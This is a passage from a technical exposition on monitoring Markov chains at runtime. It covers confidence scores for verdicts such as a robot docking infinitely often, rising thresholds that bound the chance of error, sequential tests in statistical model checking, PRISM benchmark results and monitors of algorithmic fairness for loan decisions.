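| 5 | hall | {hall, dock} | 2 | true | 1.02 |
| 6 | lift | {hall, dock}, {lift} | – | inconclusive | – |
| 7 | jam | {hall, dock}, {lift}, {jam} | – | inconclusive | – |
| 8 | lift | {hall, dock}, {lift, jam} | 1 | false | 1.01 |
| 9 | jam | {hall, dock}, {lift, jam} | 1 | false | 1.01 |

At the last step the robot has left the lift twice but the jam only once, because it is now in the jam again. This makes m = 1. The strongest rival explanation adds an exit of probability 0.01 where the robot has had the fewest chances to use it. That exit leads from the jam to the hall, and it would let the robot dock infinitely often. The chain with this exit gives the trace 0.99 times the likelihood that the induced chain does, so the lower bound of 1.01 is the exact score. An exit from the lift would fit slightly worse, because it would have gone unused twice.

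A score of 1.01 is almost no evidence. Each further departure from the state the robot has left least often multiplies the score by 1/0.99, so the score doubles about every 69 departures. To reach 100, the threshold that Esparza and Fischer use when they sample many runs, the robot must leave the lift and the jam 459 times each. Because it alternates between the two, this takes 918 steps from its first arrival in the lift. Daca and colleagues' lemma requires the same 459 visits to keep the chance of missing an exit below 1%, because its bound, (1 − p_min)ᵐ, is the reciprocal of the score, (1/(1 − p_min))ᵐ.

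With probability 1, the score eventually exceeds any given bound. Once the candidate matches the bottom component the run has entered, no new state can join it, so m never falls again. m then grows without limit because the run keeps returning to every state in that component. Before that point, the score can drop at any time. For example, a robot that has made 459 trips to the dock has a score of 100 for "true", but two moves after it first enters the lift, the monitor may report "false" with a score of 1.01.

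### Which departures count

The number m counts every time the trace has left a state, including times before the candidate existed. *Enforcing ω-Regular Properties in Markov Chains by Restarting* (Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the candidate's strength, which resets to zero whenever the candidate changes. In the example, {lift, jam} became the candidate at step 8, and the robot hasn't left the jam since, so at step 9 the strength is 0 although m is 1.

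The difference can be much larger. Suppose the robot docks 500 times, enters the lift, goes to the jam and back 300 times, and then returns from the lift to the hall. Just before the return, the candidate is {lift, jam}, the verdict is false, and the score is about 20. One step later, all four states form a single component and the verdict is true. The score is again about 20, because the robot has left each of the four states at least 300 times, but the strength is 0.

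Both ways of counting are sound for their own purpose. If there were a way out of the four-state component, the robot would have failed to take it at least 300 times, and a likelihood ratio may use all of those occasions, whatever the monitor's candidate was at the time. Esparza and colleagues need a bound on how often a run produces a misleading candidate. Because the monitor picks its candidate by looking at the trace, their proof uses only the departures that come after the choice. An operator should therefore not infer a limit on the frequency of wrong verdicts directly from m.

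### When no real system matches the induced chain

The score compares the induced chain with chains that respect p_min, but the construction doesn't ensure that the induced chain respects p_min. Suppose the robot docks 399 times and goes to the lift on its 400th departure from the hall. The induced chain gives that move a probability of 1/400, or 0.0025. If p_min is 0.01, no possible system has a transition with that probability. Chains that respect the bound fit the trace best when they give the move a probability of 0.01, and even then the trace is about five times less likely than under the induced chain.

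The ratio in the definition then has an impossible chain in its numerator and possible ones in its denominator, but the lower bound doesn't depend on this. In any chain that respects p_min and in which the verdict could be wrong, we can delete all exits from the candidate and rescale the probabilities of the remaining moves. Rescaling only raises these probabilities, so none falls below p_min. The new chain therefore respects p_min, makes the verdict correct with probability 1, and has at least (1/(1 − p_min))ᵐ times the original likelihood. So the reported number is also a valid comparison between two chains that p_min allows.

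Esparza and Fischer's remark that the lower bound always equals the true score does not hold in general, however. Their argument uses the escape construction described earlier, with the escape's probability set to p_min. This works in the example above, but the altered chain must also respect p_min, and it may not. For the robot that took the lift on its 400th departure, the score as defined is about five times the reported number. Sometimes no escape can be added at all. If p_min is 0.1 and the trace has made ten different moves from a state, those moves account for all of the probability. If this were true of every state of the candidate, a monitor that checked for it could give its verdict with certainty. The reported number is then far too low, which delays the verdict but does not overstate the confidence.

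A more serious problem is that the induced chain counts moves separately for each pair of system state and automaton state, as if the hall in one automaton state were unrelated to the hall in another. In a real product chain, the robot's chance of going from hall to lift is the same whatever state the automaton is in.

This makes no difference for GF dock, because each of the robot's states is paired with only one automaton state. It does matter if the owner requires that the robot be in the lift at most once, written G(lift → X G ¬lift). The automaton for this requirement needs three states: *unused*, *used* and *broken*. Suppose the robot moves between hall and dock for a while, enters the lift once, returns straight to the hall, and then makes 459 round trips to the dock. The trace contains a move to the lift from (hall, unused) but none from (hall, used). The candidate is {(hall, used),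 (dock, used)}, the verdict is true, and the score for p_min = 0.01 is just over 100.

But the trace shows that the robot can go from the hall to the lift, and this transition remains available after its first use. In every system that could have produced the trace, the robot has at least a 1% chance of entering the lift the next time it leaves the hall, so the verdict isn't certain in any of them. If the robot follows the two-way chain, it will almost surely enter the lift again and break the requirement.

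The inequality for the score still holds here. In any real system that fits the trace, the robot has had 459 chances in a row to move to the lift since its return and has taken none of them, so the system gives the trace at most a hundredth of the induced chain's likelihood. But the induced chain could not be the system that is running, because the exits from its hall depend on the automaton, and no real system in which the verdict is certain can replace it. The score of 100 therefore reflects a rare streak of dockings and does not support the verdict, which becomes permanently false when the robot enters the lift again.

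An additional check would remove the problem. For each pair (s, q) in the candidate, the monitor can test whether any move that the trace has made from s, with any automaton state, would lead from (s, q) out of the candidate. If so, the candidate is certainly not a bottom component, and the monitor should withhold its verdict. If not, every possible exit corresponds to a move that the trace has never made. Deleting the exit from the system's own chain then removes it for all automaton states at once, and the result is still a real system. Its likelihood rises by at least the same factor as before, since the system has left s at least as often as it has left the pair (s, q). With this check, the reported number is a ratio between the likelihoods of systems that could exist.

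A monitor could instead count moves by system state from the start and combine the resulting chain with the automaton afterwards. This would use more of the evidence, but the verdict would no longer be a clear yes or no. Suppose the owner requires the robot to dock after its first return from the lift and before it enters the lift again. If earlier moves have shown that the robot can reach both the dock and the lift from the hall, a robot that has just returned to the hall may satisfy the requirement or violate it, so the combined chain gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

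### Updating the monitor at every step

The monitor's verdict depends on which states make up the last component of the induced chain, and its score depends on the smallest departure count within that component. The frequencies of individual moves matter only for the proof. Searching the whole graph of observed moves for components after every step soon becomes too slow. Esparza and colleagues give a faster algorithm, which they designed for monitors that restart the system when a run looks bad, and it also works here.

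It numbers the states in the order in which the run discovers them. Because the components form a line, each consists of states with consecutive numbers. When the run moves from s to the next state, one of four things can happen:

| Next state | Effect on the components |
|---|---|
| not visited before | it becomes a new component at the end of the line |
| discovered after s | none, because both states are already in the last component |
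| s itself | none, but if s was new, it is now a candidate with one state |
| discovered before s | all components from that state's to the last merge into one |

The second row holds because the run has already gone from s to that state and come back. Components grow only in the case in the last row. At step 8 of the example, the robot goes from jam back to lift, and {lift} and {jam} merge. If it later went from lift to hall, {hall, dock} and {lift, jam} would merge. If the earlier state is already in the last component, as when the robot returns from dock to hall at step 5, nothing merges.

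The monitor can do this with three data structures. A hash table stores each state's discovery number. A search tree combined with a heap stores the first-discovered state of each component. To find any state's component, the monitor looks for the first-discovered state with the largest discovery number that does not exceed the state's own. Each component also has a Fibonacci heap of departure counts, a priority queue that quickly finds its smallest entry and merges with another. To compute the strength, the algorithm must store two numbers for each state, its count and the time at which the candidate appeared, so that it can recognise outdated counts without resetting them all. For m, it needs only a single running count.

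In the first three cases, the monitor performs a fixed number of operations on these structures, each of which takes O(log n) time for a trace of length n. A merge can involve many components at once, but each component enters the line once, when the run discovers its first state, and disappears in a merge at most once. Merges therefore remove at most n components over a trace of n steps, and the whole trace takes O(n log n) time, or O(log n) per step on average. A single step can take much longer, which matters if the monitor must respond within a fixed time at every step. For example, if a system goes through a million states in a circle, the monitor adds a million components one by one and must merge them all in the step that closes the circle.

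The monitor's memory use grows with the number of distinct states visited rather than with the length of the trace. Esparza and colleagues give it as O(s log s) for s visited states. The monitor doesn't store the moves between states, although the additional check described above would also require it to store those between system states.

A run that passes through millions of states may still exhaust the memory, even if it never returns to most of them. If the engineer knows the size of the largest component in the real product chain, the monitor can keep only that many of the most recently discovered states. A run never returns to a component it has left, so it would not meet the states the monitor discards again.

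Esparza and Fischer propose a variant for when this size is unknown. It starts with a limit of zero on the number of states it keeps. Whenever a new state would exceed the limit, the monitor discards the oldest component, adds the new state and raises the limit by one. If the limit is too small for the bottom component that the run has entered, the monitor keeps discarding states and treating them as new when the run revisits them, which raises the limit until the whole component fits. From then on, the verdict is correct and the score tends to infinity as before. Until then, the score covers only the departures since the monitor last added the states in question, so it may leave out an exit that the run took earlier.

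As they describe it, this variant can keep more states than the largest component of the real chain contains, although they state that it never does. For example, a system might pass once through a corridor of 1,000 states, each of which is a component by itself. The limit rises by one for every two new states, so by the end of the corridor the monitor is keeping 500 states, half of those it has visited, while the largest component has only one. Raising the limit less often, for instance only at the first, second, fourth, eighth and so on overflow, would save far more in the corridor, but the monitor would need much longer to make room for a large component.

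## How often is a confident verdict wrong?

The odds that a verdict is correct equal its score multiplied by the odds before the monitor observed anything. A score of 100 therefore means a 99% chance of a correct verdict only when the verdict was initially as likely to be true as false.

Suppose a robot has left the lift and the jam 459 times each without reaching the hall. The verdict on GF dock is false and, for p_min = 0.01, the score is about 100. Suppose also that the only possible exit leads from the lift to the hall with probability 0.01, and that the manufacturer knows how many robots of this type have it:

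| Share of robots with the exit | Chance that this robot has no exit |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.999% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 999 in 1,000 | 9% |

The trace and the score are the same in all three rows. Fischer assigns no probabilities to chains because nobody knows such shares for a newly designed robot.

Without a prior, one can instead ask what fraction of a given chain's runs end in a confident but false verdict. For a single set of states with an exit, the lemma of Daca and colleagues limits this error to 1% after 459 visits to each state, whichever chain is running. But a run may pass through many such sets, so the error over the whole run may exceed 1%.

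### A run with a hundred false candidates

Suppose the robot must pass through 100 sticking doors to return to its dock. At each step, the door in front of it opens with probability 0.01 and the robot moves through. Otherwise it stays put. After the last door, it reaches the dock and remains there. Each door is a state with a self-loop of probability 0.99, and almost every run satisfies GF dock.

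As soon as the robot has failed once at a door, that state alone becomes the candidate. It doesn't contain the dock, so the verdict is false. The score passes 100 after 459 failures at the same door, which happens with probability 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 0.0099. If the operator stops watching at the first score of 100 and acts on the verdict, the chance of acting on a false one is

1 − (1 − 0.0099)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

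With 10 doors it would be about 9%, and with 1,000 doors it would be above 99.99%.

An operator who looks only once, at a step fixed in advance, is wrong much less often. If the robot is still among the doors at that step, a score of 100 or more requires that the last 459 attempts all failed, and the chance of that is again about 1%. The 63% arises because an operator who keeps watching can wait for a high score and stop there.

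Researchers who repeat an experiment until the result looks right have the same problem. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found it in the correctness proofs of six published methods. These methods sample transitions, compute an interval for each transition probability and repeat until the overall answer is precise enough, with the full error allowance, say 1%, applied in every round. Such an interval has a 99% chance of containing the true probability at any sample size chosen in advance. Over an endless series of rounds, however, the usual intervals can be certain to miss the true value at some point, and the stopping rule may select one of those rounds. Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case in which the existing tools reliably fail, because those tools compute much wider intervals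 than necessary. The example of the robot at its doors has no such safety margin, because the 1% error is almost exact for each door.

Checking at every step instead of once doesn't raise the chance of error while the candidate stays the same, because the lemma bounds the chance that a false candidate ever reaches 459 visits. Each new candidate, however, can add another 1% to the chance of error.

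If two chains are fixed in advance and the second is the true one, the likelihood ratio of the first to the second has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the trace gets. This follows from Ville's inequality, which also underlies many tests that remain valid at every stopping time. The score lacks this guarantee because the monitor chooses the first chain after seeing the trace, and chooses again whenever the trace grows.

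### A threshold that rises with each candidate

Daca and colleagues control the error over the whole run with two changes. They use the strength defined earlier, which counts visits only from the moment a candidate appears, and they require each later candidate to have a higher strength.

The first change matters for the robot that docked 500 times, went back and forth between lift and jam 300 times and then returned to the hall. If the monitor counted departures from before the four-state candidate appeared, the candidate would be certain to reach 300 immediately, so 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5%, could not be a bound on the chance of reaching it. When the monitor counts only later departures, the lemma's bound of (1 − p_min)ᵏ holds for every candidate with an exit, whatever happened before the candidate appeared.

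For the second change, let kᵢ be the strength that the monitor demands of the i-th candidate. The chance that at least one of several errors occurs is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. The chance that any false candidate on the run ever reaches its threshold is therefore at most

(1 − p_min)^k₁ + (1 − p_min)^k₂ + (1 − p_min)^k₃ + …

With the same threshold for every candidate, this sum grows without limit. To keep it below a total error ε, Daca and colleagues allow ε/2 for the first candidate, ε/4 for the second, and ε/2ⁱ for the i-th. Setting (1 − p_min)^kᵢ = ε/2ⁱ and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

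kᵢ = (i − log₂ ε) / (−log₂(1 − p_min)).

The shares ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on add up to ε, so the error stays below ε however many candidates the run produces. For p_min = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the first candidate needs about 527 visits to each of its states, slightly more than the 459 that are enough for a single set. Each later candidate needs about 69 more visits per state than the one before.

At the doors, the chance of a false verdict falls from 63% to less than 1%. The robot fails at least once at nearly every door, so the dock is about the hundredth candidate and needs a strength of about 7,355. The robot takes 10,000 steps on average to get through the doors, and the monitor then waits more than 7,000 further steps before confirming that the robot will keep docking.

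If the number of states is known, the monitor can shorten this wait by giving every candidate an equal share of ε. A set that the run has left can never be a candidate again, because the monitor has seen an exit from it. Each new candidate either contains an earlier one or shares no state with it. Daca and colleagues conclude from this that a run has at most 2|S| − 1 candidates, where |S| is the number of states in the product chain. The doors and the dock make 101 states and at most 201 candidates, so 986 visits would be enough for each.

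If the number of states is unknown, the shares can shrink more slowly. Kueffner and colleagues compare two ways of spreading a permitted error over repeated estimates. They find that when the shares shrink exponentially, as ε/2ⁱ does, the intervals end up at least as wide as when the shares shrink like a power of i. If the estimates come at regular intervals, exponential shares even prevent the intervals from narrowing to zero. The same choice is available for candidates. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the i-th candidate can receive a share of 6ε/(π²i²). With p_min = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the thresholds, rounded up, are:

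| Candidate | Visits with shares ε/2ⁱ | Visits with shares 6ε/(π²i²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 528 | 508 |
| 2nd | 597 | 646 |
| 10th | 1,148 | 966 |
| 100th | 7,355 | 1,425 |
| 1,000th | 69,426 | 1,883 |

The slower division costs a little more for the second to fifth candidates and much less on runs that produce hundreds of them.

The monitor can also check for candidates less often. In their experiments, Daca and colleagues checked only every 1,000 steps to save computing time, which also reduces the number of candidates the monitor has to allow for. If a robot spent 10,000 steps among the doors, the monitor would find about ten candidates instead of a hundred, and the dock would need a strength of about 1,200. To keep the error bound valid, the monitor should count visits only from the check that first finds a candidate, because a candidate that survives until a check has already avoided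 its exit for a while.

### Large components take long to explore

The thresholds grow only in proportion to the number of candidates, so Daca and colleagues regard the size of the bottom components as the more important limit on their method.

The expected length of a run is at most on the order of k · B · T, where B is the number of states in the largest bottom component, T is the longest expected time to get from one state of such a component to another, and k is the value of the threshold after as many candidates as the run is likely to produce. Visiting every state of the component once takes at most B · T steps on average, and the run has to do this k times. Of the three factors, T is the one that can grow exponentially.

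For example, suppose a robot has to make 20 successful moves in a row to reach the far end of a warehouse. Each move succeeds with probability 1/2, and a failure sends the robot back to the start. Reaching the far end takes 2²¹ − 2 steps on average, about 2.1 million. If the robot returns to the start from there, all 21 positions form one bottom component. For p_min = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, even the first threshold requires eight visits to the far end, which take about 17 million steps on average. A robot that went through 21 positions in a fixed circle would visit each one eight times in 168 steps.

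A component can cause this delay even if the run eventually leaves it. In one family of chains that Daca and colleagues tested, each bottom component has only one state, but the run must first get through a component that is hard to leave. A method with access to the graph, which could stop each run as soon as its outcome was certain, needed runs averaging about 141,000 steps for a chain of 37 states, 537,000 for 39 states and 2.2 million for 41, so each additional state roughly doubled the length. Daca and colleagues' own method took 59 seconds on the smallest chain and exceeded its 15-minute limit on the other two, whereas exact calculation with PRISM took two seconds on each.

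Esparza and colleagues prove that such delays are sometimes unavoidable. They describe a chain with n states in which a run can end well or badly, and an operator restarts the system after a bad end. Even an operator who knows the whole chain needs at least 2ⁿ steps on average before the last restart, because the operator can't tell how a run will end until it has got through the difficult part. They also prove an upper bound for monitors that know p_min, which is exponential only in the size of the largest component.

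Typical components are less difficult than these bounds suggest. Daca and colleagues also tested chains in which a run passes through a line of 1,000 single states and then enters a ring:

| States in the ring | Average run length | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,489 steps | 7.8 seconds |
| 50 | 4,306 steps | 12.4 seconds |
| 500 | 177,777 steps | 431 seconds |

In the last step up, a ring ten times as large requires runs about 41 times as long. That length is still far below the theoretical bound, which contains the factor 2⁵⁰⁰ for p_min = 0.5. Daca and colleagues call their bound very conservative with respect to component size.

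### Choosing a guarantee for each use

For one final decision, such as whether to accept the robot after a trial, the operator can stop once some candidate reaches its threshold kᵢ. The chance of a false verdict is then at most ε. An operator who chose one particular set before the trial doesn't need rising thresholds. For example, testing only whether the robot can get stuck in {lift, jam} requires 459 visits to each state for an error of 1%, and all visits count.

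A continuous display can show the score as a measure of how strongly the current trace supports the current verdict. Before the verdict settles, however, a high score for a false verdict may appear and vanish several times, so the display could add a "confirmed" mark when a candidate reaches its threshold. Because the bound covers every candidate on a single run, the chance that a false mark ever appears during that run is at most ε, no matter when the operator looks. With 100 robots on the same screen and ε = 0.01 for each, the expected number of false marks is one in the worst case. Dividing ε by 100 limits the chance of any false mark on the screen to 1%, but adds about 458 visits to every threshold.

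An alarm goes off only for bad candidates, and a limit on the overall error may not keep false alarms rare among runs that satisfy the specification. If only 2% of runs satisfy it, an overall error of 1% would allow false alarms on half of them. Esparza and colleagues prove a stronger bound, which holds for p_min up to 0.5. If the alarm goes off when a bad candidate reaches the threshold kᵢ, it goes off on at most a fraction ε of the runs that satisfy the specification. On runs that violate it, the alarm goes off with probability 1, though it may take a long time.

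Most alarms may still be false if violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs violate the specification. With ε = 0.01, there may be about 100 false alarms and 10 real ones. Lowering ε to 0.00001 reduces the expected number of false alarms to at most 0.1 but raises every threshold by about 687 visits. For a robot that makes one round trip between lift and jam every minute, this would delay the alarm by about eleven and a half hours.

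## How can verdicts on single runs show how often the system meets the specification?

The robot's manufacturer can infer little about the next run from a verdict on one run. In the separate chain, 90% of shifts satisfy GF dock, regardless of what happened today. A manufacturer who has promised that 95% of shifts will satisfy it needs to check many runs, using statistical model checking.

For GF dock, the hard part is knowing when to stop each run. In 2005, Koushik Sen and colleagues proposed a first method for properties without a deadline, which ended runs at random. Ru He and colleagues showed in 2010 that this method was incorrect. Daca and colleagues instead end a run when its candidate reaches the rising threshold described above, and count the verdict at that point as the run's result.

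### Testing a threshold with imperfect verdicts

The user chooses a threshold p, a margin ε and two error bounds, α and β. If the system satisfies the specification with probability at least p + ε, the test must return "yes" with probability at least 1 − α. If the system satisfies it with probability at most p − ε, the test must return "no" with probability at least 1 − β. Either result is acceptable in the indifference region between these two values. Without this region, the test would need more and more runs as the true probability approached p.

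Suppose the monitor gives a wrong verdict on a run with probability at most δ. As the number of runs grows, the share of "true" verdicts then converges to a value within δ of the satisfaction probability. More runs reduce the random variation but not this systematic error. Daca and colleagues therefore choose δ smaller than ε and apply the test to a narrower region, from p − (ε − δ) to p + (ε − δ). For p = 0.95, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this is 0.941 to 0.959. If the satisfaction probability is at least 0.96, each run yields "true" with probability at least 0.959, so the error bounds α and β hold for the whole procedure even when some verdicts are wrong.

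A robot that has docked has certainly satisfied F dock, so only a "false" verdict can be wrong, and the region has to shrink only at its upper end.

Daca and colleagues use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each run, they divide the probability of the verdicts so far if the share of "true" verdicts is 0.941 by their probability if the share is 0.959. With α = β = 0.01, the test ends with "no" when this ratio reaches 99 and with "yes" when it falls to 1/99, and otherwise continues with another run. Each "true" verdict lowers the ratio by about 2% and each "false" verdict raises it by 44%, so one violation offsets about 19 satisfying runs.

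If every run satisfies the specification, the test returns "yes" after 243 runs. With perfect verdicts, it could use the full region from 0.94 to 0.96 and would need 219, so the imperfect verdicts add only 24 runs. Daca and colleagues report the same counts on several benchmarks, with 243 for their method and 219 for one that uses the system's graph to determine each outcome.

For the separate chain, with its satisfaction probability of 0.9, the test needs about 250 runs on average to answer "no". It needs the most runs when the probability is close to 0.95, about 3,060 on average, and the answer may then go either way. One can also fix the number of runs in advance with the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, as Arora and Rao do. Estimating the probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence then takes ln(2/0.01)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 26,500 runs, but it yields an estimate rather than just a yes or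 no. None of these numbers depends on the size of the system, just as the precision of an opinion poll depends on the size of the sample, not the population.

A smaller δ makes each run longer but reduces the number of runs. The values in the table are for p_min = 0.01 and a robot that goes back and forth between hall and dock on every run.

| δ | Runs | Visits to each state per run | Visits to each state in total |
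|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | 2,183 | 538 | 1,174,000 |
| 0.005 | 437 | 597 | 261,000 |
| 0.001 | 243 | 757 | 184,000 |
| 0.0001 | 221 | 986 | 218,000 |

A good choice for δ here is about a tenth of ε, which Daca and colleagues use in their experiments. A δ close to ε leaves almost no indifference region and makes the test very slow.

### Results on the PRISM benchmarks

Daca and colleagues built their method into PRISM and compared it with three others on PRISM's collection of test models. The first comparison covers only whether a run ever reaches a target state. One of the other methods, by Younes and colleagues, stops each run at random, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at every step. Another samples runs but first analyses the graph to find the states that cannot reach the target. The third is PRISM's exact calculation. Each method had 15 minutes and 5 GB of memory.

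| Model | States | Daca and colleagues | Random stopping | Sampling with graph | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds anonymity protocol | 68 million | 5.6 s | 340 s | 4.0 s | failed |
| NAND circuit with faults | 67 million | 6.8 s | 370 s | 148 s | failed |
| Contract signing | 1.7 quadrillion | 31 s | failed | failed | failed |
| Retransmission protocol | over 40 million | 89 s | 16 s | failed | failed |
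| Herman's protocol | 10 billion | 570 s | failed | 505 s | 1.4 s |

The contract-signing model has far too many states for any computer to list, but its only bottom component is a single state, which runs reach quickly. The test needed 1,071 runs averaging 1,401 steps, or about 1.5 million steps in total.

Random stopping was faster on the retransmission protocol because its runs stopped after about 10,000 steps on average, while Daca and colleagues' runs lasted 62,000. This is an advantage only if the user already knows a stopping probability low enough to give the right answer. Daca and colleagues suspect that a bug in PRISM's sampling engine slowed all the sampling methods on Herman's protocol.

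The method does much worse when the specification requires something to recur. In a model of two queues in a row, the bottom component has more than 501,000 states. The method took 3.4 seconds to test whether runs reach the target, because each run could stop there. It ran out of time on an LTL formula for the same model, whereas the exact calculation took 221 seconds. Similarly, for a robot moving on a grid, the method tested reachability on a 500-by-500 grid in 5.8 seconds but failed on an LTL formula for a 100-by-100 grid, which the exact calculation handled in 110 seconds. F dock and GF dock differ in the same way, because only the second requires the monitor to observe every state of the component hundreds of times.

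The method can also fail on LTL formulas when the bottom component is small. Herman's protocol has only 42 states in its bottom component, but its p_min is so small that the method must visit each state millions of times. The method ran out of time, while the exact calculation took two seconds. On most of the models with single-state components, the method was again the better choice. It checked LTL formulas for the anonymity protocol in 9 seconds and for the NAND circuit in 4, and the exact calculation finished neither. One exception was a leader-election protocol, where the method took 277 seconds and the exact calculation took 117. Daca and colleagues present their method as an addition to the existing ones, most useful for huge systems with small bottom components.

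### Many short runs or fewer certain ones

A tester with a limited number of steps can either follow many runs briefly or follow fewer runs until their verdicts are well supported. Fischer compared these options on a family of chains with two kinds of run. One kind enters a bottom component in which an accepting state recurs, so the run satisfies the specification. The other enters a component that looks similar but has an exit, and it eventually ends in a single rejecting state. The probability of satisfaction, calculated exactly with PRISM, is about 0.58.

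Fischer sampled 100 runs and allowed both methods the same total number of steps. The fixed-length method divides the steps equally among the runs and uses the verdict at the end of each. The confidence-based method follows each run until the score reaches 100, then moves on to the next. It stops when it has used all the steps, so it may use fewer than 100 runs.

When the accepting component was small, the confidence-based estimate approached 0.58 much faster than the fixed-length estimate. Runs in that component reached a score of 100 quickly, which left more steps for runs that had yet to find the exit. The fixed-length method often stopped those runs too early and counted them as satisfying the specification. The advantage disappeared when the accepting component was large, because the confidence-based method used many steps to confirm verdicts that were already correct, which left few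 runs for the estimate. The fixed-length method improved at about the same rate for every component size, because it can classify runs in the accepting component correctly without exploring the whole component.

Fewer runs also mean more random error. Even if all verdicts are correct, an estimate of 0.58 has a standard error of about 0.05 with 100 runs and about 0.10 with 25. A tester who expects large components may therefore do better with a lower score and more runs.

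Fischer points out that the fixed-length estimate comes without any statistical confidence, however accurate it is. The confidence-based estimate is better in this respect, but a score of 100 does not limit the chance of a wrong verdict on a run with many false candidates. To get the guarantee of Daca and colleagues, the tester would have to replace the fixed score with their rising threshold. A fixed budget of steps also biases the estimate slightly, because the run it cuts off is more likely to be a slow one. If slow runs violate the specification more often, the estimate will be slightly too high.

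### Estimating probabilities from one long run

Some systems offer only one run. A bank that uses a machine-learned model to decide on loans can't restart its history and sample it again. Its regulator may want to know how the model treats two groups of applicants. This question is easier than GF dock in one respect, because a finite run can provide an estimate. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), illustrate the difference with a coin. In one sense, a coin is fair if heads and tails both come up infinitely often, which no finite series of tosses can confirm or refute. In the more usual sense, it is fair if about half of its tosses are heads. We can estimate that share from a finite series, provided the coin doesn't change.

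Their monitors estimate arithmetic expressions over unknown transition probabilities. In their lending example, each applicant belongs to group A or group B, the bank grants or refuses the loan, and borrowers repay or default. Let a and b be the probabilities that an applicant from A or B gets a loan. Three common measures of fairness are then:

| Measure | Expression | Fair value |
|---|---|---|
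| Demographic parity | a − b | 0 |
| Disparate impact | a / b | 1 |
| Equal opportunity | difference between a and b among applicants who would repay | 0 |

The third is harder to monitor, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Henzinger and colleagues use Bayes' rule to rewrite it in terms of events the monitor can observe, but their formula requires that the share of each whole group that would repay is constant and already known.

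To estimate a, the monitor records 1 for each applicant from A who gets a loan and 0 for each who doesn't. In a Markov chain these results are independent, and each is 1 with probability a. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of ones among n applicants is within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of a with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ is the permitted error of the interval. For n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.043.

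For a − b, the monitor pairs the first applicant from A with the first from B, and so on. It subtracts one result from the other, which gives −1, 0 or 1, and averages these differences. The possible values span 2 instead of 1, which doubles the margin to 0.086 for 1,000 pairs. Aws Albarghouthi and Samuel Vinitsky had earlier calculated a separate interval for each probability and combined them. With their method, each interval gets only half of the permitted error, and the combined margin is 0.094. The advantage of a single interval grows as expressions get longer.

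Pairing also means that the smaller group determines how long the monitor takes. The monitor needs about 2,950 pairs to reduce the margin to 0.05. If one applicant in ten belongs to B, the bank must process about 29,500 applications to get that many.

When an expression multiplies the probabilities of two different moves from the same state, the monitor uses independent results from two separate visits to that state. The system can make only one of the moves on each visit, so multiplying the two results from a single visit would always give 0. When an expression divides by an unknown probability, as disparate impact does, the monitor computes separate intervals for the probabilities and combines them, which is less precise.

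In simulations of the bank and of a college admissions process, the monitors took less than a millisecond per update and stored between 15 and 46 numbers. Their intervals were centred on the true values. Henzinger and colleagues also built Bayesian monitors, which start from a prior distribution over the transition probabilities. These converge faster if the prior is close to the truth. In the simulations, however, their results varied greatly with the prior, and their intervals often missed the true value.

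An interval of this kind has a 95% probability of being correct after a number of applicants fixed in advance. A regulator who watches the display all year needs intervals that are all correct at once with 95% probability. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) provides them. Its formula increases the margin for a − b after 1,000 pairs from 0.086 to 0.19. These intervals are also safer for someone who looks only once, on a fixed date, because the number of observations by then is random and may depend on what the system did.

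### Why a known transition needs no p_min

The fairness monitors do not need p_min when they observe the full state, because a small error in a transition probability causes only a small error in a sum or difference. Suppose the robot has left the hall 1,000 times and has never gone to the lift. The 99% interval for the probability of that move runs from 0 to about 0.05, and it shrinks as the robot keeps docking. This is a good estimate, but the interval always contains both 0 and some positive numbers, and the verdict on GF dock may depend on whether the true probability is 0.

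With p_min = 0.01, the monitor could wait until the interval excludes every value from 0.01 upwards, which would take about 26,500 departures. The argument used for candidates needs only 459 departures for the same 1% error. It needs fewer because it uses only the fact that a move with probability of at least 0.01 has not occurred in 459 departures, whereas Hoeffding's inequality has to cover every possible probability and count.

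Long-run averages, such as the share of time the robot spends at the dock, combine both problems. Daca and colleagues first use p_min to identify the bottom component and then estimate the transition probabilities inside it from their frequencies. Rare moves can have a large effect on a long-run average. If a robot leaves one half of a building only once in a thousand steps, a small error in that probability changes the estimated time it spends there considerably. Their error bound is therefore

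(1 + ξ/p_min)^(2B) − 1,

where ξ is the largest error in any transition probability and B is the number of states in the component. For two states, p_min = 0.01 and a 1% chance of error, estimating the average to within 0.08 requires about 98 million visits to each state. The bound covers the worst case, but it shows how much more a long-run average can demand than a verdict on GF dock.

### Averages when part of the state is hidden

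An outside auditor may see each applicant's group and the bank's decision but not the credit score or other factors behind it. Successive observations may then depend on each other through the hidden state, so the auditor can't treat them as independent. Henzinger and colleagues' 2025 monitors require stronger assumptions in this case. All hidden states must be able to reach one another, and the system must not be locked into a fixed cycle. It must also have run long enough that the probability of each state no longer changes, so that monitoring starts in the stationary distribution. The auditor must also know an upper bound on the mixing time, which is the number of steps the system takes to come close to that distribution from any starting state.

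They explain the need for such assumptions with two coins, one that shows heads with probability 0.9 and one that shows tails with probability 0.9. If the system picks a coin at random before every toss, heads and tails balance out in the long run. If it picks a coin once and keeps it, the average over all runs is still balanced, but each run has 90% heads or 90% tails. The separate chain has the same structure. Its probability of satisfying GF dock is 0.9, but a monitor cannot learn this from a single run, however long, because the robot never sees the other half of the building.

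Suppose the system keeps its coin but swaps it with a small probability c before each toss. In the long run, heads and tails balance again. But the first swap takes 1/c tosses on average, and until then the observations look like those from a system that never swaps. No finite series of tosses can rule out a sufficiently small c, so the auditor needs the bound on the mixing time for the same reason that a monitor of GF dock needs p_min.

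The bound can make the intervals very wide. For the average of a single observation with values between 0 and 1, the margin after t steps is

√(9τ · ln(2/δ) / (2t)),

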